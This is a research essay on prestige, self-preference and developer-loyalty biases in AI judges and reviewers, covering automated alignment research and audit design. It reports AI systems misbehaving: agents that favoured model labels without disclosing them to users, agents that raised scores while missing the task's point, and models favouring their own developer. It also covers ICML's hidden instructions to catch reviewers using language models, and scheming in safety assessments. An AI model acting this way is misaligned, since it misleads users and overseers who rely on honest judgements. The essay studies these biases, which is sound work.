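The judge trained on citations never saw an author's name, but its training labels still reflected the extra citations that famous laboratories receive. Suppose that these laboratories favour certain topics, run experiments on very large models and write their abstracts in a similar way. Rewarding the judge for choosing their papers makes it more likely to choose those topics and that style. It would then rank an unknown author's equally good idea from another tradition lower, even in a perfectly blinded review.

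An audit that swaps the names on a paper would miss a model's preference for a laboratory's style. The model could also score zero on a recognition test, because it can prefer the style without being able to name the laboratory.

In one example from Tong and colleagues, their judge correctly predicted that a July 2025 paper on a new training algorithm would get more citations than one on generating practice data. The judge's stated reasons were the topic and its staying power. But the algorithm paper shares several authors with the technical report on Qwen3, a widely used family of models, so we can't tell from the citation counts how much of its lead came from the algorithm and how much from the team's visibility.

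There is also evidence that models can take this shortcut. When Gong and colleagues used a prompt variant that described each tier by listing journals, untrained models routinely listed journals and matched the summary to one by topic and style, without evaluating the idea. The researchers excluded this variant from their main comparison for that reason, but training on journal tiers still rewards the same shortcut, whether or not the model states it.

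Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would beat chance if surface cues were enough. This is unconvincing, because a model learns which cues go with which tier from the training examples. When the researchers cut the summaries to 40 to 60 words, a large trained model fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a small one fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. This suggests that the small model, at least, had relied heavily on the framing and detail that the shorter summaries left out.

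### Judgement that experts cannot put into words

Those who train on such records have a serious argument. Individual reviewers agree only slightly more often than they would by chance, yet over decades their combined decisions sort work into fairly stable tiers. Gong and colleagues conclude that the members of a field collectively know more about good ideas than any of them can explain. If so, no written rubric could convey this knowledge, but a model might learn it from thousands of decisions.

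Their results in management research fit this view. Eleven leading models given written criteria averaged 31.1%, and the majority vote of a panel of 48 journal editors and board members reached 41.6%. The best trained model reached 59.2%. A model trained to reason before answering reached only 40.3%, as expected if the knowledge is hard to put into words.

These figures show that a model can learn a pattern in journal decisions, but not that the pattern reflects quality. The panel rated how good each idea was, whereas the model was trained on 4,479 examples of which journal published what. If the journals had favoured fashionable topics, a panel that judged quality perfectly would still have lost to a model that had learned that preference. The panel's vote was also a weak measure of expert opinion, since each summary had only about three ratings and the figure leaves out the 31 of 120 summaries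 on which the vote was tied.

Much of the trained models' lead seems to come from learning where the borders between tiers lie. In the four-way test, training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 30 points, from about chance to 55.0%. When the task was only to pick which of two ideas had appeared in the better journal, training raised it by about 8 points, from 76.0% to 84.3%.

The best evidence that trained judges learn more than fame comes from Tong and colleagues. Their citation judge also predicted which of two ICLR submissions had received the higher review scores, with 88.5% accuracy, up from 76.8% before training. ICLR has hidden authors' names from reviewers since 2018, so fame was less likely to affect most of those scores. But the pairs were easy to judge, because each matched one of the year's highest-rated papers with one of its lowest-rated.

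Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought. The standards in their training data also go out of date. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent articles, while the same model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. Safety research has a shorter record than management research and changes faster, so a model trained on past safety work could become outdated quickly.

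### Changing the pairs, the raters or the outcome

The simplest remedy is to train only on pairs of papers whose authors are equally well known. If both papers in the worked example came from the famous laboratory, fame would triple both citation counts. Papers worth 20 and 40 citations would get 60 and 120, so the better paper would still have more. Tong and colleagues matched authors this way only in their test, which also had stricter pairing rules than training did. Ten years of papers yielded just 541 test pairs.

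Pairing each paper with another by the same author would exclude anyone who has written only one. Pairing papers by their authors' level of fame is better, because unknown groups are then compared with each other. But the judge still doesn't learn how to compare papers across levels, and it may keep preferences it had before this training.

*From Newborn to Impact* (2025) describes another approach, which is to train a citation predictor with GroupDRO, a technique that gives extra weight to the groups of papers on which the predictor does worst. This keeps the predictor from fitting mainly the papers with prestigious backgrounds, and should make its forecasts for little-known authors more accurate. But if those authors get fewer citations for equally good work, an accurate forecast will still rank their papers lower.

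When experts label pairs blind, they pick a winner without seeing the author's name, so the name can't influence the label. But this labelling is slow: by a rough calculation, TASTE's raters took about 90 hours to produce 166 clear preferences, so 6,000 pairs would take more than 3,000 hours. The raters should also come from several organisations and research traditions, or the model will learn one group's taste.

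Measured outcomes are the best protection where they exist, but they can take a lot of work to obtain. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of the unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used. Results already in published papers take much less work to collect, and parts of safety research have them, such as how often a defence stops an attack. However, benchmark scores don't measure whether a problem was worth working on.

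It therefore makes sense to train a judge on measured results to predict whether a method will work, and on blind expert labels to assess whether the project matters. Training on citations suits a judge meant to forecast attention. No study has compared these remedies on the same papers, but Wen and colleagues' test for shortcuts could be used to do so. They listed 289 features that might mislead their judge, such as mathematical complexity, and split the test pairs by whether the winner or the loser had more of each. On average, the judge was right 81.3% of the time when the feature favoured the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. An evaluator could likewise split pairs by the fame of the laboratory. A judge that had learned to favour prestige would do much worse on pairs in which the lesser-known group had the better idea.

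## Tracing the bias through automated alignment research

When a conference misjudges a paper, the mistake mostly affects that paper. In automated alignment research, a verdict also influences what the AI systems propose next, so a small prestige bias could grow from round to round, or later results could correct it.

### One turn of the cycle

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another version of the paper on agents that reduced faults such as deception, describes such a cycle. Each run focuses on one fault. Four "librarian" agents write the shared survey of known methods. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then propose and test methods in parallel for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training for each method. Every score goes to a leaderboard and a forum, which all five agents read before they propose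 again.

Status could affect the outcome at nearly every step. The last column of the table is inference, because Chen and colleagues did not test their system for prestige bias.

| Step | Who or what decides | What a preference for status could do |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of earlier work | Librarian agents | Leave out good but little-known methods |
| Ranking of candidate methods | The agent that thought of them | Put the familiar method first |
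| Filter on proposals (used in some runs) | An AI judge | Stop a good plan before anyone tries it |
| Approval of the code | An AI monitor | Go easier on work that resembles its own |
| Scoring | A program, sometimes with an AI grader | Little, unless a model grades free-form answers |
| Forum and leaderboard | The scores | Pass on whatever the earlier steps let through |

What the agents read seems to affect their results. In runs on sycophancy, they achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1% without it. Removing the survey reduced their share from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the effect sizes are rough.

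### What can stand in for a famous author

A proposal written by an agent has no famous author, but it does have references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined the references that ten models supplied for academic writing in four fields. Among the references that were real, the median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,132 depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in those fields.

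That comparison exaggerates the bias because people also cite famous papers far more often than typical ones. Human reference lists would be a fairer baseline. Still, *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models' reference lists strongly favoured highly cited work, recent work and prestigious venues. Both results concern the references that models suggest, so neither shows that a judge gives a proposal a higher score for citing famous papers. An evaluator could test that by swapping the citations in otherwise identical proposals.

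A technique can also have a reputation. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents mostly settled on the method that dominated the literature on each fault. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This may be sensible, since a method can be popular because it works. For two other faults, the agents switched methods once a different one scored better, but without scores they might have kept the popular one. It is not yet known whether AI judges prefer a technique because a leading laboratory uses it.

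Sometimes a file records which model produced each piece of work, and that label can sway a reviewer as an author's affiliation can. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked two coding agents to pick the best of four answers to each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all four answers, but they labelled them at random with the names of four older models. A fair grader would have picked each label 25% of the time, but both agents favoured the labels of more capable models. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent picked the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's agent favoured GPT-4o on general questions but not on proofs. Neither agent mentioned the labels in its reports to the user.

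Betley and colleagues then tried two instructions. Asking the agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. The second instruction amounts to blinding, because an agent that follows it never reads the label.

A label can also lower a proposal's rating. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the required statement about AI use. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change the ratings. Disclosing that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments led three of the six AI reviewers to give significantly lower ratings. When asked only for a rating, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored these papers 0.19 points out of ten lower, and Gemini 4 Argon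 scored them 0.48 points lower.

Some versions of the statement named the agent as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Three language models rated these versions, each with and without writing a review first. In five of the six cases, naming Claude lowered the ratings least, even when the reviewer was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. That looks more like an effect of the name's reputation than a preference for the reviewer's own company, though Leysen and colleagues did not test the differences between names. If every proposal in a pool makes the same disclosure, their ranking should change little, but the effect matters more when a funder compares agents' proposals with people's.

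AI reviewers have been shown to score hedged papers lower. A paper can be framed confidently without a human author, so an agent that learns to drop its hedges would score higher, just as a human author would.

### Text that resembles the judge's own

Prose is the cue that most deserves attention in an automated cycle, because the model judging the proposals may be the same one that wrote them, or a closely related one. The evidence supports some versions of this concern much better than others.

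Models seem to prefer text written by models. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same item. When the items were papers, they chose the AI-written abstract about 61% of the time. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether each model also preferred its own writing to that of other models. There was no sign of this for abstracts, where models on average chose their own 60.5% of the time and other models' 61.5%. Across abstracts, products and films, the estimated preference for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

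Other tests of self-preference have also had mixed results. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) examined 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three did neither.

Telling a judge that the work is its own has a clearer effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose story elements from a fixed list and then rated the selections. The selections contained no prose that could reveal which model had made them. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for selection quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. But all ten models gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to selections labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was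 true. The gap was 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. Leysen and colleagues report that such labels also shifted ratings of research proposals.

Preference for a model's family, meaning models from the same developer and series, has better support. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families judge answers to general chat questions. The obvious test is whether a Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers to everyone else's, but Qwen may simply write better answers. By that test Qwen looked very biased (16 percentage points) and Yi not at all. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and compared the judges:

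family preference = support from the same family's judge − average support from the other judges.

By this measure, Gemma favoured its own family by 8.4 points, Qwen and Yi by 7.6 each, and Llama by 3.4. Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity. Judges could predict their own family's text more easily, and accounting for this shrank the estimate by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause.

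Preference for AI text over human text is harder to establish in real peer review than in simulations. In a simulation called *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from real conferences, using word patterns to estimate where people had used AI. At ICLR, scores in AI-assisted reviews were higher than those in human reviews by 0.25 points for human-written papers and 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers. The difference between these two gaps disappeared once the researchers accounted for the papers' quality. AI-assisted reviews gave weak papers higher scores in general, and more of the weak papers were AI-assisted.

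If one model writes every proposal, as in TASTE, a judge's general preference for AI prose gives no proposal an advantage. In a mixed pool, the family preference found by Awuni and colleagues would help proposals written by models in the judge's family. This is an inference from their test on chat answers, which nobody has repeated with safety proposals.

### Loyalty to the developer

A judge might also favour the company that made it. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models to discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own company's controversies than about other companies', while models from Google, Meta and Alibaba did not clearly do so. xAI's models showed the largest effect, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean total praise for the model's own company and total criticism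 of every other.

Betley and colleagues found that such a preference can influence which papers a model cites. In their test, an invented user choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one asked only for relevant research. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a paper on how employees can make their work more meaningful in 50% of its answers when the dull job was at Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias in this test, and Google's showed a slight bias in the opposite direction. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude first, so the results aren't a fair ranking of companies.

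Many safety proposals aim to find faults in a particular company's model. A judge made by that company might see less value in such a project, and a librarian agent might give more space to work that makes the company look good. Neither study tested this, but Betley and colleagues warn that AIs would be less useful as monitors if they favoured AIs from the same company. Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 as both the researcher and the monitor in their experiment.

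### How a small bonus changes who gets selected

Suppose half the proposals have a cue that the judge favors, which raises their scores by 0.2 standard deviations, though the two halves are equally good. Awuni and colleagues measured an average family preference of 6.7 points in paired comparisons, which converts to a bonus of roughly this size.

If scores in each half follow a bell curve, the cut-off for the top 5% overall lies 1.75 standard deviations above the ordinary half's average. About 6.0% of the favoured proposals exceed it, but only 4.0% of the others, so the favoured half gets 6.0 / (6.0 + 4.0), or 60%, of the places. The imbalance grows as selection gets stricter:

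| Share of proposals selected | Places that go to the favoured half |
|---|---|
| 50% | 54% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 1% | 63% |

With 1,000 proposals and 50 places, the favoured half would get about 30 places and the other half about 20. Yet even if the judge assessed quality perfectly apart from the bonus, the average quality of the selected proposals would fall only from 2.06 to 2.05 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who checked only whether the selected projects were good would miss the bias. To find it, they would have to count how many places went to proposals with the cue.

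Leysen and colleagues measured something similar with real reviews. They simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, then let one accepted paper at a time disclose that an agent had done the research. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer, the share of accepted papers that lost their place was 18 percentage points higher after the disclosure than after a second review alone. Gemini 4 Argon lowered its ratings more than twice as much, but the increase was only 16 points. With a third reviewer, Jev, the increase was 13 points when papers were ranked by its hard ratings and 77 points when they were ranked by its soft ratings. The soft rating fell for almost every paper, so many of those just above the cut-off dropped below it.

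### When repeated rounds enlarge the gap

None of these studies tested a judge with a known preference in a running research cycle, so the effect of repeated selection has to be inferred. That effect depends mostly on where new proposals come from. The table continues the example, with the top 5% selected each time, and shows the percentage of places that go to the favoured half.

| Source of the next proposals | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
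|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh pool, always half and half | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Half fresh, half in the proportions last selected | 60 | 65 | 67 | 68 | 69 |
| All in the proportions last selected | 60 | 70 | 78 | 84 | 89 |

If agents only imitate earlier winners, the odds in favour of the cue rise by about half each round. A steady supply of new ideas limits this rise, but the favoured half still ends up with more than it deserves.

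Measuring the results of selected projects does not always remove the bias. Suppose agents run all the selected projects, measure their quality without error, and let only the best tenth influence the next round. If the judge was accurate apart from the bonus, these winners would again be split evenly between the favoured half and the other half, because the proposals that needed the bonus would be the weakest ones selected. But if the judge was as noisy as the weak reader in the earlier example (reliability 0.2), the favoured half would still supply about 57% of the winners. Many good proposals from the other half would never have been run, so their results could not be measured. Running a few rejected proposals at random would give some of them a chance to influence the next round.

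The gap can also close because every agent learns to cite the same famous papers and use the same techniques. The cue then no longer gives any proposal an advantage, but the proposals have become more alike.

### Whether AI research is already narrowing

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five systems and five models, four of them small. They converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart the ideas were. Within an area, the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to the agents' starting papers than later human work was, with average distances of 0.32 and 0.41 respectively.

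Models may also propose fewer kinds of ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that models tend to propose linking or combining existing approaches, while people's ideas are more varied. This held across model families and scientific fields. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) notes that groups of agents can also converge too early because of how they interact.

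None of this shows that biased judges cause the narrowing. In Tang and Yang's study, a system that ranks competing ideas in a tournament produced slightly more varied ideas (0.563) than asking a model once (0.546), and human papers were more varied than either (0.599). So the ideas were already narrow before any judge selected among them, and this kind of selection did not make them narrower. A tournament whose judge favours famous citations might give a different result.

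Zhong and colleagues ran a test closer to repeated rounds, in which each agent had an assigned topic and could read the proposals from earlier rounds. For proposals about automated research, reading one another's work hardly changed how varied the agents' citations were. The score fell from 27.9% to 26.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and rose slightly with two other models. Assigning topics may matter much more. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's agents chose their own topics, their ideas scored 12.9% for variety, compared with 63.3% when they had assigned topics and could read earlier proposals. The human papers scored 87.5%. The test shows that agents can read one another's work without narrowing, but it doesn't show whether they would narrow under repeated selection, because no proposals were discarded between rounds.

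### When nobody notices the error

Bias is most dangerous when nothing besides the judge can correct it. Bowkis and colleagues call research tasks *crisp* if experts can reliably check the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and *fuzzy* if reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photo contains a bus. They are concerned with fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, and they give deciding which research directions deserve resources as an example.

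Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan in which each generation of AI helps to establish whether the next one is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next system is to be *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming.

One reason is that individual results may contain errors that reviewers miss. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. The other reason is that errors can be correlated across results. AI researchers with the same weights and training data are likely to share blind spots, and their papers may rest on the same assumption.

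Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten papers depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5%. Someone who treated the errors as independent would be far too confident that at least one paper was right.

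Bowkis and colleagues don't discuss prestige, but a judge that prefers one laboratory's techniques seems likely to make errors more correlated, because it would select papers that share that laboratory's assumptions. It would also reject the work most likely to expose those errors. A second judge from the same model family might then approve the selection, and their agreement would look like confirmation. This is inference, and Bowkis and colleagues' paper is an argument about future systems, not an experiment.

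### When results are measured

Chen and colleagues instead gave agents ten known faults to fix, all with public benchmarks, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data a model reads). The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best method for each fault also improved the model on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen.

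For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers supplied ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven, because the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and the people couldn't revise theirs. In another comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. So on these problems, a poor starting point probably does little harm, since agents can discard it within hours.

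An earlier project had a similar result on a different measurable problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the agents' final score as 0.97, where 1 would match a model trained on correct answers. The nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

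These results resolve the concern about biased selection only where a score decides what survives, and that score may measure the wrong thing. For example, the search that Chen and colleagues filtered for novelty did at least as well as the ordinary search on the benchmarks, but in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, its winning method was much better at reducing power seeking and worse at reducing sycophancy. Researchers at Arcadia Impact describe related problems in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Their agents often raised a score while missing the point of the task, and people who read the long logs often misunderstood what had happened.

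The two papers therefore describe different parts of safety research. The experiment by Chen and colleagues covers reducing a known fault once someone has chosen a way to measure it, and they say their results may not carry over to open-ended work. The argument by Bowkis and colleagues covers deciding what to measure, what a good score implies about a more capable model, and how to combine many results into one verdict. A judge biased toward famous work would mostly waste computing time in the first case but could change the conclusion in the second. This division may also change, because Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design their own measures eventually. If a biased judge helps choose one of those measures, the mistake will affect all later work that aims for a high score on it.

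## Testing a reviewer before use and deciding how far to rely on it

An operator has to look for bias before an automated reviewer affects real decisions, because each applicant sees only one score and can't know what the same proposal would have received under another name. A full audit tests names and wording in combination, which also shows whether confident writing helps a famous laboratory more than it helps an unknown author.

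### Building the test

The best test material is unpublished papers and proposals, used with their authors' permission, because a model may recognise published work. The texts should be close to the cut-off, where a small shift in score can change the outcome. To find them, the operator scores each candidate several times with the authors hidden and keeps those whose average falls near the cut-off. The operator should then discard these scores, since some texts will have landed there by chance.

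Each text appears under four different author lines: an unknown independent researcher, an academic at a respected university, a member of a leading AI laboratory, and no author. Each author line is used with both a cautious and a confident wording of the text, which makes eight versions. The invented personal names stay the same while the institutions change, and several institutions represent each level. Every text has to be believable under all the author lines, which rules out plans that need a company's unreleased model.

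A ninth version has no author name and contains a severe planted flaw, such as a control group that can't test the hypothesis. Reviewers' scores for this version help show how much a gap between two names matters. A gap of 0.2 points is a tenth of the flaw's effect if the flaw lowers the score by 2 points, but two-thirds of it if the flaw lowers the score by 0.3.

The operator runs every version several times, in separate sessions and with the settings planned for real use. In *56.5% Score Drift*, Voss (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of the papers. With only one run per version, the operator could not distinguish this drift from an effect of the name.

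The operator should also write down the analysis before the first run, including the main comparisons, the largest acceptable shift and how refusals will be treated. This matters because in Howell and colleagues' audit, grouping the same answers differently made one standard error 26 times larger. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate economics and policy research, plans in *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* to register its analysis early and test whether author names and institutions change AI ratings. For a safety reviewer, the two main comparisons should be between a leading laboratory and an unknown author, and between confident and cautious wording.

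### How many texts the audit needs

The number of texts depends on the smallest shift worth detecting, δ, and on σ, the standard deviation of the difference between two versions of the same text:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. If σ is 1 and δ is 0.2 points, n is 7.84 / 0.04, or 196 texts.

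A standard deviation of 1 is a reasonable starting guess. In an experiment at ICML 2026 described below, pairs of human reviewers scored the same 940 papers on a six-point scale, and the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.1. An AI reviewer's scores may vary less, so an estimate from a pilot with 30 texts should replace this guess.

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many texts, so 0.1 points takes 784 and 0.05 takes 3,136. The rough estimates given earlier for university names ranged from almost nothing to 0.18 points, so an audit of 196 texts could easily miss a typical effect of affiliation, though it would probably find a wording effect like GLM 4.7's 0.78 points.

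Testing whether confidence helps famous authors more takes about 392 texts, twice the basic number of 196, because a difference between two differences has twice the variance of a single difference. Splitting the 5% risk of a false alarm between the two main comparisons raises the basic number to about 238.

Repeated runs help up to a point. Suppose half the variance comes from randomness between runs and half from real differences in how much a name affects the review of each text. Averaging five runs per text then reduces the number of texts needed from 196 to 118, but no number of runs reduces it below 98.

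Reviewing nine versions of each of 196 texts five times takes 8,820 reviews. At the AAAI-26 price of under a dollar per review, that costs less than $9,000, about what The Unjournal spends on five papers with two human evaluators each. Finding enough borderline texts is harder. The Alignment Project's 800 applications might include enough, but a funder with only 50 borderline applications could not reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.4 points.

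### The same bonus in different roles

The acceptable size of a shift depends on how the reviewer's score will be used. The table shows how a 0.2-point bonus would affect one group of papers if scores were spread as they were at ICML 2026. Papers' average scores there had a standard deviation of 0.72, and the conference accepted about 27% of papers.

| Role of the AI reviewer | Chance of passing without / with the bonus | Who can correct the error |
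|---|---|---|
| Comments to authors | No direct effect | The author, by ignoring a bad comment |
| One of four reviews, averaged | 27% / 29% | The other reviewers and the chair |
| First screening that removes the lower half | 50% / 61% | Nobody, unless people read some of the rejects |
| Final decision | 27% / 37% | Whoever hears an appeal |

An audit that can detect a bias of 0.2 points is therefore adequate for a reviewer that supplies one score in four. If the reviewer decides alone, the audit would have to detect a bias of 0.05 points to keep the damage equally small, which takes sixteen times as many texts. Soft ratings and repeated runs would reduce that number, but few safety funders could test nearly enough texts.

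### Results that should stop or narrow deployment

The operator should pass a reviewer only if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies within the limit. A statistically insignificant gap isn't enough, because a small audit will miss real effects. With 196 texts and a standard deviation of 1, the interval extends 0.14 points each way, so a reviewer meets a limit of 0.2 only if the observed gap is below about 0.06.

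| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A severe planted flaw lowers the score no more than an unknown author's name does | Stop: do not use the reviewer in any role |
| Names shift scores beyond the limit, and the model often recognises hidden authors | Comments only |
| Names shift scores beyond the limit, but the model rarely recognises hidden authors | Score only texts without names |
| Confident wording shifts scores beyond the limit | Comments or narrow factual questions, no ranking |
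| The interval extends past the limit on either side | Test more texts before using any scores |

Bias from wording needs a stricter response than bias from names because the operator can't delete a text's tone the way they can delete a name. Anyone quoting the share of borderline decisions that change should first convert it to a share of all decisions. If a quarter of all applications are borderline and 8% of those decisions change, those changes make up only 2% of all decisions.

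### Better comments than paid experts

The best evidence for relying on AI reviewers concerns the comments they write. King and Worthington used reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their human review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, once with the experts' instructions and once with a custom prompt and web search.

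GPT-5.5 then compared each AI review with the human one in both orders, and the AI review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. It won 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on which of King and Worthington's measures was used. Three former journal editors, who didn't know that AI had written any of the reviews, compared ten pairs and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*).

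The AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington compared reviews of similar length or rewrote the human ones in the AI's style, which suggests that the AI judge wasn't simply favoring long reviews or AI prose. When the judge could see the manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

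Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, lists other objections: a language model generated the criteria, few of the papers were qualitative, and the editors may not have known the papers' fields. These objections cast doubt on the near-perfect win rate as a measure of how much better the AI reviews were, but they don't explain the lower rate of incorrect claims.

Length may matter more in other settings. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns human reviewers had raised than an individual reviewer did, but that most of this advantage disappeared after adjusting for length.

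### How AAAI-26 evaluated its AI reviews

The organisers of AAAI-26 evaluated their system with a survey and a test. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated human and AI reviews on nine criteria, using a scale from −2 to 2. Biswas and colleagues report that AI reviews scored higher on six. The AI reviews had their largest lead, 0.67 points, in identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews dwelt more on minor issues and contained somewhat more technical errors. People chose whether to answer, so the averages may not represent opinion across the conference.

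For the test, a language model inserted 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The full system found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the errors about a paper's significance, such as a misleading account of earlier work. In the survey's written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was also poor judgement of novelty and importance. TASTE found the same weakness in AI judgements of safety proposals.

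Neither evaluation could detect prestige bias. The AI reviews had no scores, and nobody submitted the same paper under two names.

### What happened when ICML restricted AI

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment comparing two policies at ICML 2026, which received 24,661 submissions. One policy banned reviewers from using language models, while the other let them use the models to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work.

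The researchers moved a random tenth of the papers whose authors accepted either policy (1,686 papers) to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of these papers, which had an average score of 3.31, and 26.5% of the rest, which averaged 3.32. In a separate comparison, reviewers randomly assigned to the two policies read the same 940 papers. Their scores differed by 0.002 points on average, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.07.

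This is good evidence that the choice between these two policies barely affected average scores, but much weaker evidence about the effects of AI use, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. An AI-text detector classified only about half of the sampled reviews under the ban as human-written. The average effect could also be near zero if a bias raised some papers' scores and lowered others. The experiment didn't vary authors' status.

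ICML tried to enforce the ban by hiding instructions in each paper under it. These told any language model to include two unusual phrases in its output. The organisers caught 398 reviewers who were also authors and rejected 497 of their submissions, but this method flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban.

For a safety funder, the rule-breaking may matter more than the null result. A funder can audit and blind its official reviewer, but a panel member can still paste a proposal with the applicants' names on it into a different chatbot and ask whether it is any good. Survey respondents suggested that conferences provide their own model and log its use, which would help but wouldn't stop people from using others.

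### Useful comments and fair verdicts

An author can check a comment against the paper and ignore it if it is wrong, but can't check a score this way because the score depends on how heavily the reviewer weighed each point. A model could write identical comments about two versions of a proposal and still give a 7 to the one attributed to a famous laboratory and a 6 to the other.

In The Unjournal's pilot, GPT-5 Pro's critique of a paper on forest regrowth apparently covered 88% of the human experts' main criticisms, but GPT-5 Pro placed the paper at the 87th percentile and the experts placed it at the 50th. The case is only suggestive, because the 88% was also estimated by a GPT model, which turned out to have counted some differing criticisms as matches. But it shows how a review can contain most of the right points and still reach a very different verdict.

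King and Worthington's experiment has no verdicts to examine, because rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a draft is good enough for a particular journal. The experiment also didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers.

Agreement with human scores doesn't establish fairness either. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a system by Jiang and Ng whose scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two humans agree with each other. A model that copied the humans' preferences exactly would also do well on that measure.

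### The case for AI review and the case against letting it decide

The best argument for AI review is that people can test and correct it in ways they can't with a human referee. A referee can't forget a paper and read it again under another name, but an operator can have a model do this thousands of times, control everything it sees, change the procedure and measure whether the bias has shrunk. Human review is hardly neutral, since 65% of reviewers rejected a paper under a novice's name and 23% under a Nobel laureate's.

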